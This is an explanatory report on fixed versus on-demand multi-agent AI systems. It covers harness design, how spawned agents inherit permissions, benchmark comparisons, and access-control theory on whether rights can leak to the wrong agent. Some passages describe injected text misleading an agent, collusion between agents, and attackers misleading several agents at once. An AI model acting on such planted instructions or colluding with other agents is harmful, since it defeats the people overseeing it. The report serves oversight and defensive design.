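# Fixed pools of AI agents and agents created on demand: what each design means for oversight and safety

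## What is the difference between a fixed pool of agents and agents created on demand?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a search engine or a payment system, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task or hits a limit. Many systems use several agents together. In a fixed pool, the builders configure every agent before any work arrives and keep the same set for all of it. With on-demand creation, software starts new agents during the work, each for one piece of a task, and ends them afterwards. Developers usually call starting such an agent "spawning".

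The choice matters for safety because the usual ways of controlling software rely on people knowing what is running. A security team reviews a component before it goes live, gives it an account with certain permissions, reads its logs, and knows whom to contact when it misbehaves. These practices suit a pool of three agents, but it is less clear how well they suit agents that exist for a few minutes. They may work just as well, since a short-lived agent with two tools can be easier to reason about than a permanent one with twelve.

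### What an agent system consists of

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a function from a context to an output and calls the software around it a "harness". The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system stores its state and when a run has to stop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it, as cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026). A harness can be as small as mini-SWE-agent, which, according to Barbaste and colleagues, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model a single tool, a command line.

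In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) uses "agent" more loosely to mean any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The stricter sense, which requires a loop and tools, suits questions of oversight better because a component without tools can do damage only through whoever acts on its output.

The model is a function, so it keeps nothing between calls. The instructions, permissions, saved notes and history that make an agent the same agent from one day to the next are stored in the harness. It therefore helps to distinguish a template from an instance. A template is a stored definition of a role, with instructions, tools and a choice of model. An instance is one running agent started from a template, and its set of permissions is its grant. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, keeps its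 templates as text files. The sample file in OpenCode's user guide, *Agents*, defines a code reviewer in about a dozen lines. It specifies a model, denies the reviewer permission to edit files or run shell commands, and instructs it to list findings in order of severity. Each instance started from the file gets its own fresh context.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. (Barbaste and colleagues use the word differently, for software that coordinates whole harnesses.) A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, creates or directs. Subagents can sometimes have subagents of their own. The first agent and all its descendants form an agent tree.

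The last part is the deployer, the software component that creates agents on demand. It can be an orchestrator, in which case a language model makes the choices, or ordinary code with fixed rules. EU law uses "deployer" to mean the company or public body that runs an AI system, which this report calls the "deploying organisation".

### One insurance claim in each design

A hypothetical insurer handles 400 claims a day. All the numbers in this example are invented. In Design A, the insurer runs three standing agents, one for intake, one for assessment and one for payment. In Design B, it runs a deployer that creates four agents for each claim, or 1,600 instances a day, and gives each agent some subset of 12 available tools.

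Suppose a customer reports a burst pipe and sends a plumber's invoice and six photographs. In Design A, routing code puts the claim in the intake agent's queue. The intake agent reads the documents and records the policy number, the date and the amount. The routing code passes this record to the assessment agent, which looks up the policy, compares the invoice with what it covers and proposes a sum. The payment agent then checks the bank details and orders the transfer. Each agent handles the next claim with the same instructions and tools. Someone at the insurer set all three agents' permissions before the first claim came in, and only the payment agent can move money.

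In Design B the deployer, here an orchestrator agent, starts by reading the claim and working out what it needs. It settles on a reader for the invoice, an examiner for the photographs, a policy checker and an agent to prepare the payment. For each one it goes through the same steps:

1. It picks a stored role or writes a new one, with instructions for this claim.
2. It selects tools from the twelve. The photo examiner might get an image viewer and a database of repair costs.
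3. It selects the context. The photo examiner needs the pictures and the customer's account of the damage, and has no use for the bank details.
4. It starts the instance and waits for the result.
5. It ends the instance and uses the result for the next step or the final decision.

The next claim, say for a bicycle stolen abroad, may lead to four other roles, including a translator for a police report. No one at the insurer needs to have thought of a translator beforehand.

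The first three steps amount to filling in a form. For example, *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) describes a system that converts Oracle database code to PostgreSQL. Its deployer turns each task into a configuration with a role, a model class, a system instruction, permitted tools, results from earlier tasks, an iteration limit, a token budget (tokens are the units of text that models process), an output format, a set of validators and an escalation policy. Every field comes from facts about the task or from policy, so two tasks with the same relevant features should get equivalent agents, even if the code to convert differs.

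A quick way to tell the designs apart is to check whether the number of agent calls can be known before the task starts. Weber compared 22 systems and sorted them partly on this basis. In a workflow, developers set the sequence of steps in advance, which fixes the number. In a typical "copilot", one router agent recognises the request and one specialist carries it out, so the number is two. Weber lists the number for coding agents as open and unbounded, because the model keeps delegating until it judges the work complete. Weber worked alone and largely from vendors' descriptions, so any single product may be misclassified. *Subagents*, a guide from ClickHouse, a database company that offers both designs, makes a similar distinction. It describes an "agent chain" as a graph of agents that run in a fixed order, whereas a parent with subagents picks a subagent at run time. In ClickHouse's version,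 the parent sees only a child's final answer, not its intermediate steps. If the insurer built Design B that way, its deployer would see four conclusions about the burst pipe but none of the work behind them.

### Five choices inside two labels

The labels "static" and "on demand" each combine five choices: who decides that an agent should exist, when it is created, what template it starts from, what rights it has, and how long it lasts. Builders can make these choices separately, and existing products show that they do, so a system need not be entirely static or entirely on demand.

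The best evidence on whether the model or the software controls the creation of agents comes from source code. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found five in which the main agent can spawn others, each through a different mechanism. In Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the model controls the whole life cycle of the agents it spawns. It has tools to spawn an agent, send it input, resume it, wait for it and close it, and it decides when to use them and what task to assign. In OpenCode, the model also creates agents, but it can only choose among types defined in the software (build, plan, explore and general), and the software enforces each type's permissions. The explore agent, for instance, can read files and run shell commands, but tools for writing are off by default.

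Of the remaining three, OpenHands sends delegation through the same event log as every other action, so the creation of a child agent is recorded automatically. Gemini CLI runs the child in a separate loop with its own deadline and gives it one last turn to produce output when time runs out. Cline offers simpler tools for starting a new task or using subagents. A sixth system, Prometheus, has no explicit spawning. Its developers nested one graph of steps inside another, and software controls the moves between them.

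Rombaut used versions from early 2026, and these products change quickly. By November 2026, OpenCode let users add their own role files, with a parent agent's permissions determining which of those roles it could launch. Codex's stated policy has also changed. According to *Subagents*, OpenAI's June 2026 Codex guide, Codex spawns agents only when the user explicitly asks. The model still operates the spawning mechanism.

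Such a rule is more reliable when the product enforces it than when the agent is only told to follow it. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the guide to a hosted service called Claude Managed Agents, suggests telling the agent to describe its plan and wait for approval before it launches a large group of agents. The guide adds that nothing enforces this, since the service has no approval step. Claude Code has an approval step for "dynamic workflows", short JavaScript programs that the model writes to create agents. Under the manual settings, the user sees the planned phases and can read the script before the run starts. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* also lists the settings that skip the approval prompt, so whether a person approves the agents depends on how the user has configured the product.

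In a dynamic workflow, the model decides once, when it writes the program, and the program then determines what runs next. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) contrasts this with static workflows, which developers write themselves and which tend to be generic because they have to handle every edge case. The difference shrinks if a user saves a script that worked and runs it again, because the script is then a fixed procedure that someone can inspect. The number of agents can still vary between runs, as in Anthropic's sample script, which lists the files in a folder and starts one agent per file.

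The agents in a fixed pool exist before work begins, whereas on-demand systems can use different triggers to create them. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that starts an agent when a message arrives for a conversation that has none running. In *AgentSpawn* (2026), a spawn controller monitors a coding task in progress and creates specialised child agents when it detects that the task has become complex, so nobody knows at the start whether it will create any.

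An agent created on demand can come from a definition written earlier or from one written for the task at hand. Claude Managed Agents supports both. The developer creates a "predefined" agent in advance and puts it on a list. The system pins it to a particular version, so later edits to the definition have no effect until the developer updates the list. The parent agent, or a workflow it has written, defines an "inline" agent when handing out the work, and the definition exists only in that request. Inline agents are on by default, and a developer who wants only listed agents has to switch them off separately for direct delegation and for workflows.

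Agents created from a stored template are not always predictable. *Holos* (2026) describes a large multi-agent system that stores agent profiles in a database and turns them into running agents when they are needed. As it assembles each agent, the system picks tools from a repository of more than 8,000 tool servers, adding a little random noise to the selection so that agents with similar profiles do not all get the same tools. The database-conversion system instead aims to create equivalent agents for equivalent tasks. A reviewer could say much more in advance about its agents than about those in the *Holos* system, so knowing that both systems create agents on demand is of very little help in judging how predictable those agents are.

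### How an agent gets its rights

Permissions vary at least as much as templates. In OpenCode, a child uses the permissions in its own role file. In Codex, according to OpenAI, a child inherits the session's sandbox policy, which limits the files and networks it can reach. A role file can set a different policy, such as read-only access, but choices the user makes during the session override the file's defaults. In Claude Managed Agents, a predefined agent has the tools in its own definition, while an inline agent has the tools of the agent that the session runs. Anthropic states that developers cannot narrow an inline agent's access to external tool servers the way they can for a predefined agent. All agents in a session, of either kind, share one sandbox, one file system and one set of stored credentials.

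OpenAI's Multi-agent interface makes the broadest choice of these products. It is a beta feature for developers who build on the company's models, and OpenAI documented it in November 2026 roughly as follows. The developer sends a request with the feature switched on. That starts a root agent, which can create subagents and combine their results into the final answer. The root and its subagents have six actions for coordinating:

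- `spawn_agent` creates a subagent and assigns its first task.
- `send_message` leaves a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn.
- `followup_task` gives an existing subagent more work and starts or resumes its turn.
- `wait_agent` waits for an update from the others.
- `interrupt_agent` breaks off another agent's current turn but keeps its context.
- `list_agents` returns the current tree, with each agent's status and latest task.

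Each agent's name is its path in the tree, like a folder path on a disk. The root is `/root`, a reviewer it creates is `/root/reviewer`, and a tester that the reviewer creates is `/root/reviewer/tester`. The name therefore shows an agent's full line of descent, which a label like "worker 7" would not.

Agents with different names have the same rights. Every agent in the tree runs on the model specified in the request and can use every tool configured in it. If the insurer built Design B as a single request with all 12 tools, the photo examiner could call the payment tool, even if its instructions told it only to examine photographs. The insurer's own application executes calls to the tools it has defined, so it could refuse some of them, but the insurer would have to write that check itself. OpenAI recommends using a single agent instead when a developer needs a fixed, deterministic order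 of execution.

Agents can have narrow or broad rights under either design. Prometheus, whose steps are fixed in software, gives five file tools to the step that edits code and only a command runner to the step that verifies the fix. This division of rights is finer than any in the Multi-agent interface. Rights can also change while an agent runs, without a new agent being created. Rombaut found that Codex CLI rebuilds the model's tool set for each call and includes a tool the model can use to request wider access partway through a session.

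### How long an agent lasts

Some agents created on demand are disposable, but others remain available after they finish a task. In Claude Managed Agents, the server archives the threads of a workflow's agents by the end of the run. A subagent that the main agent has called directly remains available until someone archives it, and it keeps the history of its earlier turns. In the Multi-agent interface, none of the six actions deletes an agent, and a parent can bring a finished one back with a follow-up task. Codex CLI has a tool for closing agents, which the model may or may not use.

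Standing agents do not have to run continuously. *From Skills to Talent* (2026) describes a system organised like a company, in which agents start executing only when a task reaches them and consume no computing resources otherwise. The system stores all their state outside the running process. *Agyn* similarly shuts down an idle agent's process, keeps its files and conversation history, and attaches both to a new process when the next message comes. An engineer looking at the servers would call this on-demand execution. For oversight, it matters more that the agent's memory and role carry over from one process to the next, along with any error or hostile instruction it has saved. Someone assessing a system should therefore ask what persists between tasks, because how long a process runs is a poor guide to how long the agent lasts.

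The table sets several of these systems beside the two designs of the invented insurer.

| System | Who decides | When | Template | Rights | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A (invented) | The insurer's staff | Before any claim arrives | Stored | Fixed for each role | Until staff change the pool |
| OpenCode | The parent model, among roles it may launch | During a session | Role file | The role's own | A child session, open to further rounds of work |
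| Codex, per OpenAI | The user asks, the model creates | During a session | Built-in or custom role file | The session's sandbox policy, with overrides | Until closed |
| Multi-agent interface, per OpenAI | Root agent or subagent | During a request | Task text from the parent | Every tool in the request | Open to follow-up tasks |
| Claude Managed Agents (inline), per Anthropic | The main agent or its workflow | During a session | Written at hand-out, unsaved | Tools of the session's main agent | Until archived, or the end of the workflow run |
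| Design B (invented) | The deployer | When a claim arrives | Picked or written for the claim | Some subset of 12 tools | Until it returns its result |

The insurer could also change only one column. It could still create 1,600 instances a day but start them all from a handful of reviewed templates, or it could keep its three standing agents but wipe their memory after every claim. Either change would affect what its staff can check and how mistakes can carry forward, even though the system would keep the same label.

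## What do builders gain by creating agents on demand?

Builders who create agents on demand mostly hope for faster and better work. In the insurer's Design B, the invoice reader and the photo examiner can work at the same time, and each sees only the material it needs. The deployer can also create specialists, like the translator, that nobody defined in advance. OpenAI recommends its Multi-agent interface for similar reasons, saying that independent tasks finish sooner in parallel and that separate contexts keep unrelated work from interfering. A new agent can also have narrower permissions than its parent, which matters more for safety than for performance.

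Creating agents on demand also avoids idle agents, but this probably saves little, because a model costs money only when something calls it. Builders save mostly on upkeep, since they don't have to maintain a translator role that only one claim in a thousand needs.

The main drawback of creating agents on demand is the extra tokens they use. Each new agent has to read its instructions and background, and the harness sends that material to the model again on every call. Handoffs also lose information when a child agent returns only a summary. Agents that work separately can duplicate each other's work, especially since copies of one model tend to make similar choices.

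### AOrchestra

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system that creates agents to order. It defines any agent by four things: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The orchestrator can either delegate, by filling in these four fields and starting an agent with them, or finish and give its answer. A subagent works for up to 50 steps and returns a summary, any files it produced and any errors. The orchestrator then writes the next assignment, with a limit of ten attempts. The subagents run one after another, so the system gains nothing from parallel work.

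One test question asked how many of twelve Chinese zodiac figures, shown at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in 2015, have a visible hand. The orchestrator's first assignment listed the wrong museum objects. The first subagent reported this, and the orchestrator told the second to ignore those objects. The fifth subagent ran out of time, but it had noticed that long sleeves hide the snake's hands, and the orchestrator included this in the sixth subagent's context. The orchestrator gave the right answer, eleven, after using nine subagents and spending $3.06. All nine assignments specified an instruction, a context and a model, but none used the optional field for selecting tools.

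Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on three benchmarks: 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web and working with files and images; 70 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0; and 100 software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on the first try, with the best competing system's score in brackets. AOrchestra's orchestrator was always Gemini 3 Flash, and the model in the left column ran its subagents and the competing systems.

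| Model | GAIA | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 (OpenHands, 66.1) | 52.9 (mini-SWE-agent, 34.3) | 82 (ReAct, 64) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.9 (OpenHands, 63.6) | 31.4 (mini-SWE-agent, 30.0) | 76 (mini-SWE-agent, 84) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.6 (OpenHands, 54.6) | 35.7 (Claude Code, 34.3) | 70 (OpenHands, 68) |

The margins are between 14 and 19 points with Gemini 3 Flash, but range from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 6 with the other two models. The paper's headline figure, a 16.28% relative improvement with Gemini, does not follow from its results, in which the average margin over the best competitor is about 16.8 percentage points. The text also reports a 64-point gain on Terminal-Bench, but the gain calculated from the scores is 18.6 points.

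These results support few conclusions about fixed pools. ReAct (a bare loop of reasoning and acting), OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent are single agents. Only Claude Code could call on predefined subagents, and Ruan and colleagues left it out of GAIA as unsuitable. On SWE-Bench, Claude Code solved 22% of the tasks with Gemini and 25% with Haiku, while ReAct solved 64% and 63%. A gap that large probably means that Claude Code ran poorly in this setup, regardless of the merits of fixed roles. On Terminal-Bench with Haiku, AOrchestra beat Claude Code by one task out of 70.

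Specialisation may also explain little of the gain. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench the orchestrator's prompt has no field for tools, and in the main comparison there was only one model to choose from, so the orchestrator could vary only the instruction and the context. It could also try again, and 34 of the GAIA questions took more than five attempts to solve. A GAIA question cost $0.79 on average with Gemini, against $0.07 for ReAct. If the competing systems get three tries and credit for any success, the best of them reach 73% on GAIA, 51% on Terminal-Bench and 85% on SWE-Bench. If something could pick out the successful try, three tries would therefore close or nearly close the gap on the two coding benchmarks, but not on GAIA.

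The evidence for a clean context is more direct. On 50 GAIA questions, Ruan and colleagues varied only the context each subagent received. The average score was 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant history, 86% when it passed on none and 84% when it passed on everything. The scores by difficulty level imply overall scores of 92%, 84% and 84%, so the advantage was between four and six questions. The results also depend heavily on the orchestrator. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the assignments for Gemini subagents, the GAIA score fell from 80% to 57%. Training the small model on about 2,000 recorded examples raised the score to 68%.

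### One agent against a team

More recent studies use stronger models and compare a single agent with a lead agent with helpers. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), the testing company Vals AI had two models build 50 web applications, both alone and as a lead agent that could create up to five subagents at a time. Each setup ran once.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score, alone / team | Cost per application, alone / team | Median minutes, alone / team |
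|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% / 84.9% | $1.22 / $3.07 | 12.4 / 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% / 90.4% | $4.82 / $8.54 | 38.4 / 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% / 91.2% | $4.08 / $9.10 | 20.3 / 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% / 93.2% | $23.77 / $122 | 74.7 / 174.1 |

Only the 7.3-point gain for Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. Letting a single Sol agent reason longer raised the score more than adding a team did, but it cost 1.6 times as much as the medium-effort team and took three times as long. Teams did not always save time. Sol's lead split the work within minutes, while Opus's lead usually wrote a shared plan before sending out builders and testers in successive rounds. Most of the extra money went on rereading. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application, compared with 55 million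 for the single agent.

Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, found a similar pattern on tasks that require writing a whole program. Parallel subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one extra sentence telling a single agent to start by probing the reference program recovered most of the gain. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol checks its own work more, and its gain from subagents was smaller. In long runs, a single agent that periodically started a new session with an empty conversation made faster early progress than one that kept its history. A builder can therefore get some of the benefit of a clean context without creating a second agent.

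Cohere, an AI company, saw a bigger difference on ProgramBench, where agents must recreate 200 programs that they can run but not read. According to @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*, a Japanese trade-press report on the October 2026 study, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 52.1% and a lead with workers scored 61.8%. More detailed instructions narrowed the gap to 57.7% against 63.1%, and the teams cost four to seven times as much as the single agent. Cohere then limited the workers to one phase of the job. With workers doing only the research and planning, the team scored 63.6% and the whole benchmark cost $249, compared with 63.2% and $510 when workers were used in every phase.

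Cohere also fixed the number of research workers in advance and used a cheaper model for them. The score rose from 59.6% with two workers to 61.8% with sixteen, because each extra worker examined more of the program's behaviour. Adding workers to write code helped only up to four. Because these teams had a preset size, a fixed pool can also get at least part of the benefit of parallel research.

Some developers now train their models to direct other agents. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can create up to 100 subagents without predefined roles and coordinate up to 1,500 tool calls, according to a company statement quoted by Simon Willison. Moonshot says this cuts running time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message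 each other. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematics problem in a few days. Groups of this size can clearly do valuable work, but it is hard to tell how much their freedom to organise themselves contributed without comparing them to a fixed team on the same problem.

### Assigned and self-chosen targets

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) may look like such a comparison. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, their own virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents each search an assigned section of code.

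Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (about ten per million), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million (about three per million). But Anthropic had directed the independent agents to the core code, and roughly half of the group's findings lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per finding. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the independent agents found nine that the group missed.

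Neither method created agents during the run. The group was a fixed pool of 45 agents that chose their own work. The experiment therefore compares assigning targets in advance with letting agents choose them, and it doesn't show whether builders should create agents on demand. The group could also talk, review findings and run for longer, so the experiment changed several things at once.

Another Anthropic experiment tested role assignment more cleanly. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Some groups formed their own teams, some received a list of team types, and some had one agent as chief executive. The way roles were assigned made little difference, and the games were bad in all three cases. The choice of model mattered more for coordination. In the largest groups, agents running on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 code changes and completed few of them, whereas newer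 models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping each agent to its own files.

### The advice to use fewer agents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) advises companies to merge many of their subagents into one main agent. In comparisons across several business customers, a single agent with "skills", stored instructions loaded when a task needs them, frequently produced better work than a team of subagents, and often did so faster and at lower cost. One customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system, according to a German summary, KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). The summary adds that Anthropic does not name its customers, so outsiders cannot check the comparisons. However, Anthropic sells subagent features and earns more when customers use more tokens, so it has little commercial reason to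 exaggerate the benefits of a single agent.

Anthropic's advice mainly criticises fixed roles, such as routers, planners and subject specialists that companies define in advance, often one per department, until the system copies the organisation chart. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel tasks that need a fresh, disposable context. A builder who follows this advice could end up with fewer standing agents but as many temporary ones as before.

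Neubig makes an older argument of the same kind in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, a post on the OpenHands blog. The post dates from the time of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, so its view of what models can do is out of date. In its example of a coding system with five fixed roles, the agent that verifies a fix cannot locate the fault again if it needs to, because only another agent has the tools for that. A deployer could avoid this problem by giving a new verifier the missing tools. Neubig's other objection, that agents lose important details when they pass on only a summary, applies to both designs. The same blog has since published the opposite case, in which Geng (2026) argues that a single agent struggles with coding jobs that take hours. That post, *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, describes a team of agents that work on separate branches and use tests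 to coordinate.

Problems usually arise when several agents write to the same files. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), an article from the coding-agent company Cognition, explains that parallel agents make unstated choices about style and unusual cases, and that these choices often conflicted in earlier systems. Cognition has had success with a narrower design in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes. This fits Cohere's finding that workers helped most with research and planning on ProgramBench. OpenAI recommends a single agent when each step depends on the previous one, when the task is small, or when agents would compete to change the same resource. Anthropic's rule of thumb for Claude Code is to consider subagents when a task involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent parts, according to @IT's *「Claude Codeでトークン浪費」の原因 Anthropicが明かす「サブエージェント」5つの使い所と止め所*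 (2026).

### Which tasks benefit

The evidence for gains is strongest on tasks where agents can search, read or test separately and report to one agent that combines the results, such as answering research questions or exploring an unfamiliar program. For building software, subagents usually add a few points at two to five times the cost, and stronger models seem to benefit less. These studies don't support using subagents for short tasks or for work in which each step needs the full result of the previous one.

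Most of this evidence is about using several agents, and much less is about creating them on demand. None of the studies compared a fixed pool with an on-demand system using the same models, tools and budget. I suspect on-demand creation helps most when subtasks are hard to predict, as with GAIA's questions, because a builder can't easily prepare roles for them. An insurer whose claims nearly all need the same three steps would probably lose little performance by keeping its fixed pool, so it could choose between the designs mainly on safety and cost.

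## How much can be checked before the agents run?

A company can check a fixed pool of agents before using it because all the agents already exist. At the insurer, a reviewer of Design A can read three sets of instructions, confirm that only the payment agent can move money, run each agent on a few hundred old claims and sign a document that names the versions tested. A reviewer can't check Design B's agents individually in advance because they don't exist until a claim arrives.

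The signature covers only what each agent is told and which tools it has; the agent still chooses its own steps. The assessment agent may propose a different sum if a customer words the same facts differently. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to small changes in wording among the weaknesses of language models. They add that in many settings consistent success over repeated trials matters most.

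Tests can therefore only estimate an error rate. If an agent handles 300 test claims without a serious error, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1% (as a rule of thumb, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean trials). At 400 claims a day, a rate just under 1% means almost four serious errors daily. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes fewer than one a year, the insurer would need about 438,000 clean trials, all on claims like those the agent will handle. The results also go out of date if the supplier releases a new version of the model to replace the one tested, even though the pool looks the same.

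Testing the agents separately also misses failures that arise when they work together. Suppose testers gave the assessment agent tidy records typed by staff. In service it reads records written by the intake agent, and one of them repeats a plumber's remark that "the full amount is agreed". The assessment agent treats the remark as an approval. Both agents passed their tests, but nobody tested them together on such a record. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that checking agents one at a time cannot capture collusion, cascading failures or misplaced trust between agents. Reid and colleagues likewise name multi-agent evaluation as a gap in the methods their controls depend on. The gap affects both designs, although in Design A the insurer can at least test the same three agents together as often as it likes.

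### Counting the permission sets

Design A has three permission sets to review. In Design B, an agent can have any combination of the 12 tools, which allows 2¹², or 4,096, permission sets for each agent. A claim with four agents allows about 281 trillion combinations of these sets. These counts exclude the instructions, which the deployer can word in endlessly many ways.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 4,096 sets of tools would need more than eight working weeks, but a program could check them all against a rule almost instantly. If the insurer forbids any agent to have both the tool that reads customers' documents and the tool that pays, 3,072 sets remain. If it also limits each agent to three tools, 288 remain. If the deployer may only use six reviewed templates with fixed tools, at most six sets remain. The amount to review depends on how much freedom the deployer has,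 and hardly at all on whether it creates 16 agents a day or 1,600.

The insurer can also test Design B from the outside, by running 300 old claims through the whole system and counting the serious errors. The arithmetic is the same as for Design A, even though each claim gets different agents, and the test also covers how those agents interact. But the test reveals little about unusual claims, for which the deployer may assemble a set of agents that was never tested.

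### Can a permission reach the wrong agent?

A list of permissions describes the start of a run, and it can change if agents can pass permissions on or create and equip other agents. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked whether anyone can work out in advance what such changes might lead to. They were writing about shared computers on which programs create files and start other programs, but the same question arises when a deployer creates agents.

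Their model records permissions in a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, meaning something that can act, such as a running program. Each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects have columns too, because one program can have rights over another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the matrix for Design B might look like this:

| | Photographs | Payment tool | Photo examiner |
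|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | read | use | own |
| Photo examiner | read | none | none |

The matrix changes only through a finite set of commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. In Design B, one command might let a parent pass a tool to a child. If the parent owns the child and can use the tool, the command enters "use" in the child's cell for that tool.

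Harrison and colleagues then asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not have it before. They called this a leak. A leak can be harmless, since owners often share their files on purpose. The researchers therefore suggested removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking the question.

They proved that no algorithm can answer it for every system. The proof uses permissions to imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. It works as follows:

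1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another right, which only the subject at the machine's present position has.
4. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones.
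5. When the machine moves past the last cell so far, the command creates a new subject.

The machine's final state is also a right, and this right leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can tell for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so no algorithm can tell for every matrix whether a right will leak. Harrison and colleagues also showed that the question can be undecidable for one particular set of commands, so designing a separate algorithm for each system would not always help.

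The imitation needs an endless supply of new subjects. If no command can create subjects or objects, the matrix has only finitely many possible states, and a computer could in principle check them all, though this may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question is then "PSPACE-complete", which means that every known method for answering it can take exponential time. With three agents and 12 tools, the matrix has 36 cells. If each cell either contains the right to use the tool or doesn't, about 69 billion matrices are possible.

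A fixed pool is therefore easy to check only if its permissions are fixed too. In Design A no command changes them, so a reviewer can read the answer from the initial matrix. If the three agents could pass tools to one another, the reviewer might have to consider billions of cases, even with no new agents. Codex CLI's model can request wider access partway through a session, so even a single agent's permissions may change.

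Harrison and colleagues found that creating subjects doesn't complicate the analysis in one case, when every command has only one step. No command can then both create a subject and give it rights, so new subjects are interchangeable and the analysis needs at most one of them. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found a mistake in the proof of how hard this case is and offered a correction. The case is of little use here because deployers need to both create agents and equip them.

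The result doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared it to the fact that no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous. Designers of programming languages get around this by using kinds of grammar for which a test exists. Designers of agent systems can similarly choose analysable rules for creating agents.

### Rules that allow creation but keep the question easy

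The take-grant model was a response to this negative result. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, studied one small set of rules instead of allowing arbitrary commands. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, presents the rules as changes to a diagram in which an arrow from x to y shows the rights x has over y. Two rights, "take" and "grant", control how the others spread.

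- **Take:** if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has.
- **Grant:** if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has.
- **Create:** x can create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights that it has.

Although subjects can create any number of other subjects, a computer can decide whether p could ever obtain a right over q in time proportional to the size of the initial diagram. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, treated the case in which everything in the diagram is a subject. In that case, p can obtain the right exactly when some subject s already has it and a chain of arrows marked "take" or "grant", each pointing in either direction, connects p to s. When the diagram also has passive objects, the conditions are more complicated but still quick to check.

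An example from Snyder shows why the direction doesn't matter. Subject a can grant rights to c but cannot take any from it, and c has a right over b that a lacks. To get that right, a creates an empty object d, over which it has take and grant rights, and gives c the grant right over d. Then c grants d its right over b, and a takes that right from d. Subjects could create endlessly many such objects, but the test allows for all of them without listing any.

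This trick works only if c cooperates. Snyder worked out the smallest number of subjects that have to act for a right to reach a given place, which he called the size of the "conspiracy". In an agent system, this would be the number of agents an attacker has to mislead. It may overstate the protection if the agents run on the same model and read the same hostile text, because whatever misleads one could mislead them all.

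Take-grant is too simple for most real policies. *The Schematic Protection Model* (Sandhu, 1988) supports more varied ones by giving every subject a permanent type when it is created. A fixed table lists which types may create which others. The leak question stays decidable, and is often quick to answer, as long as the table has no loops in which one type can create a second that can, directly or through others, create the first. A type may still create subjects of its own type if each new subject starts with no more power than its creator, which is one version of the attenuation rule.

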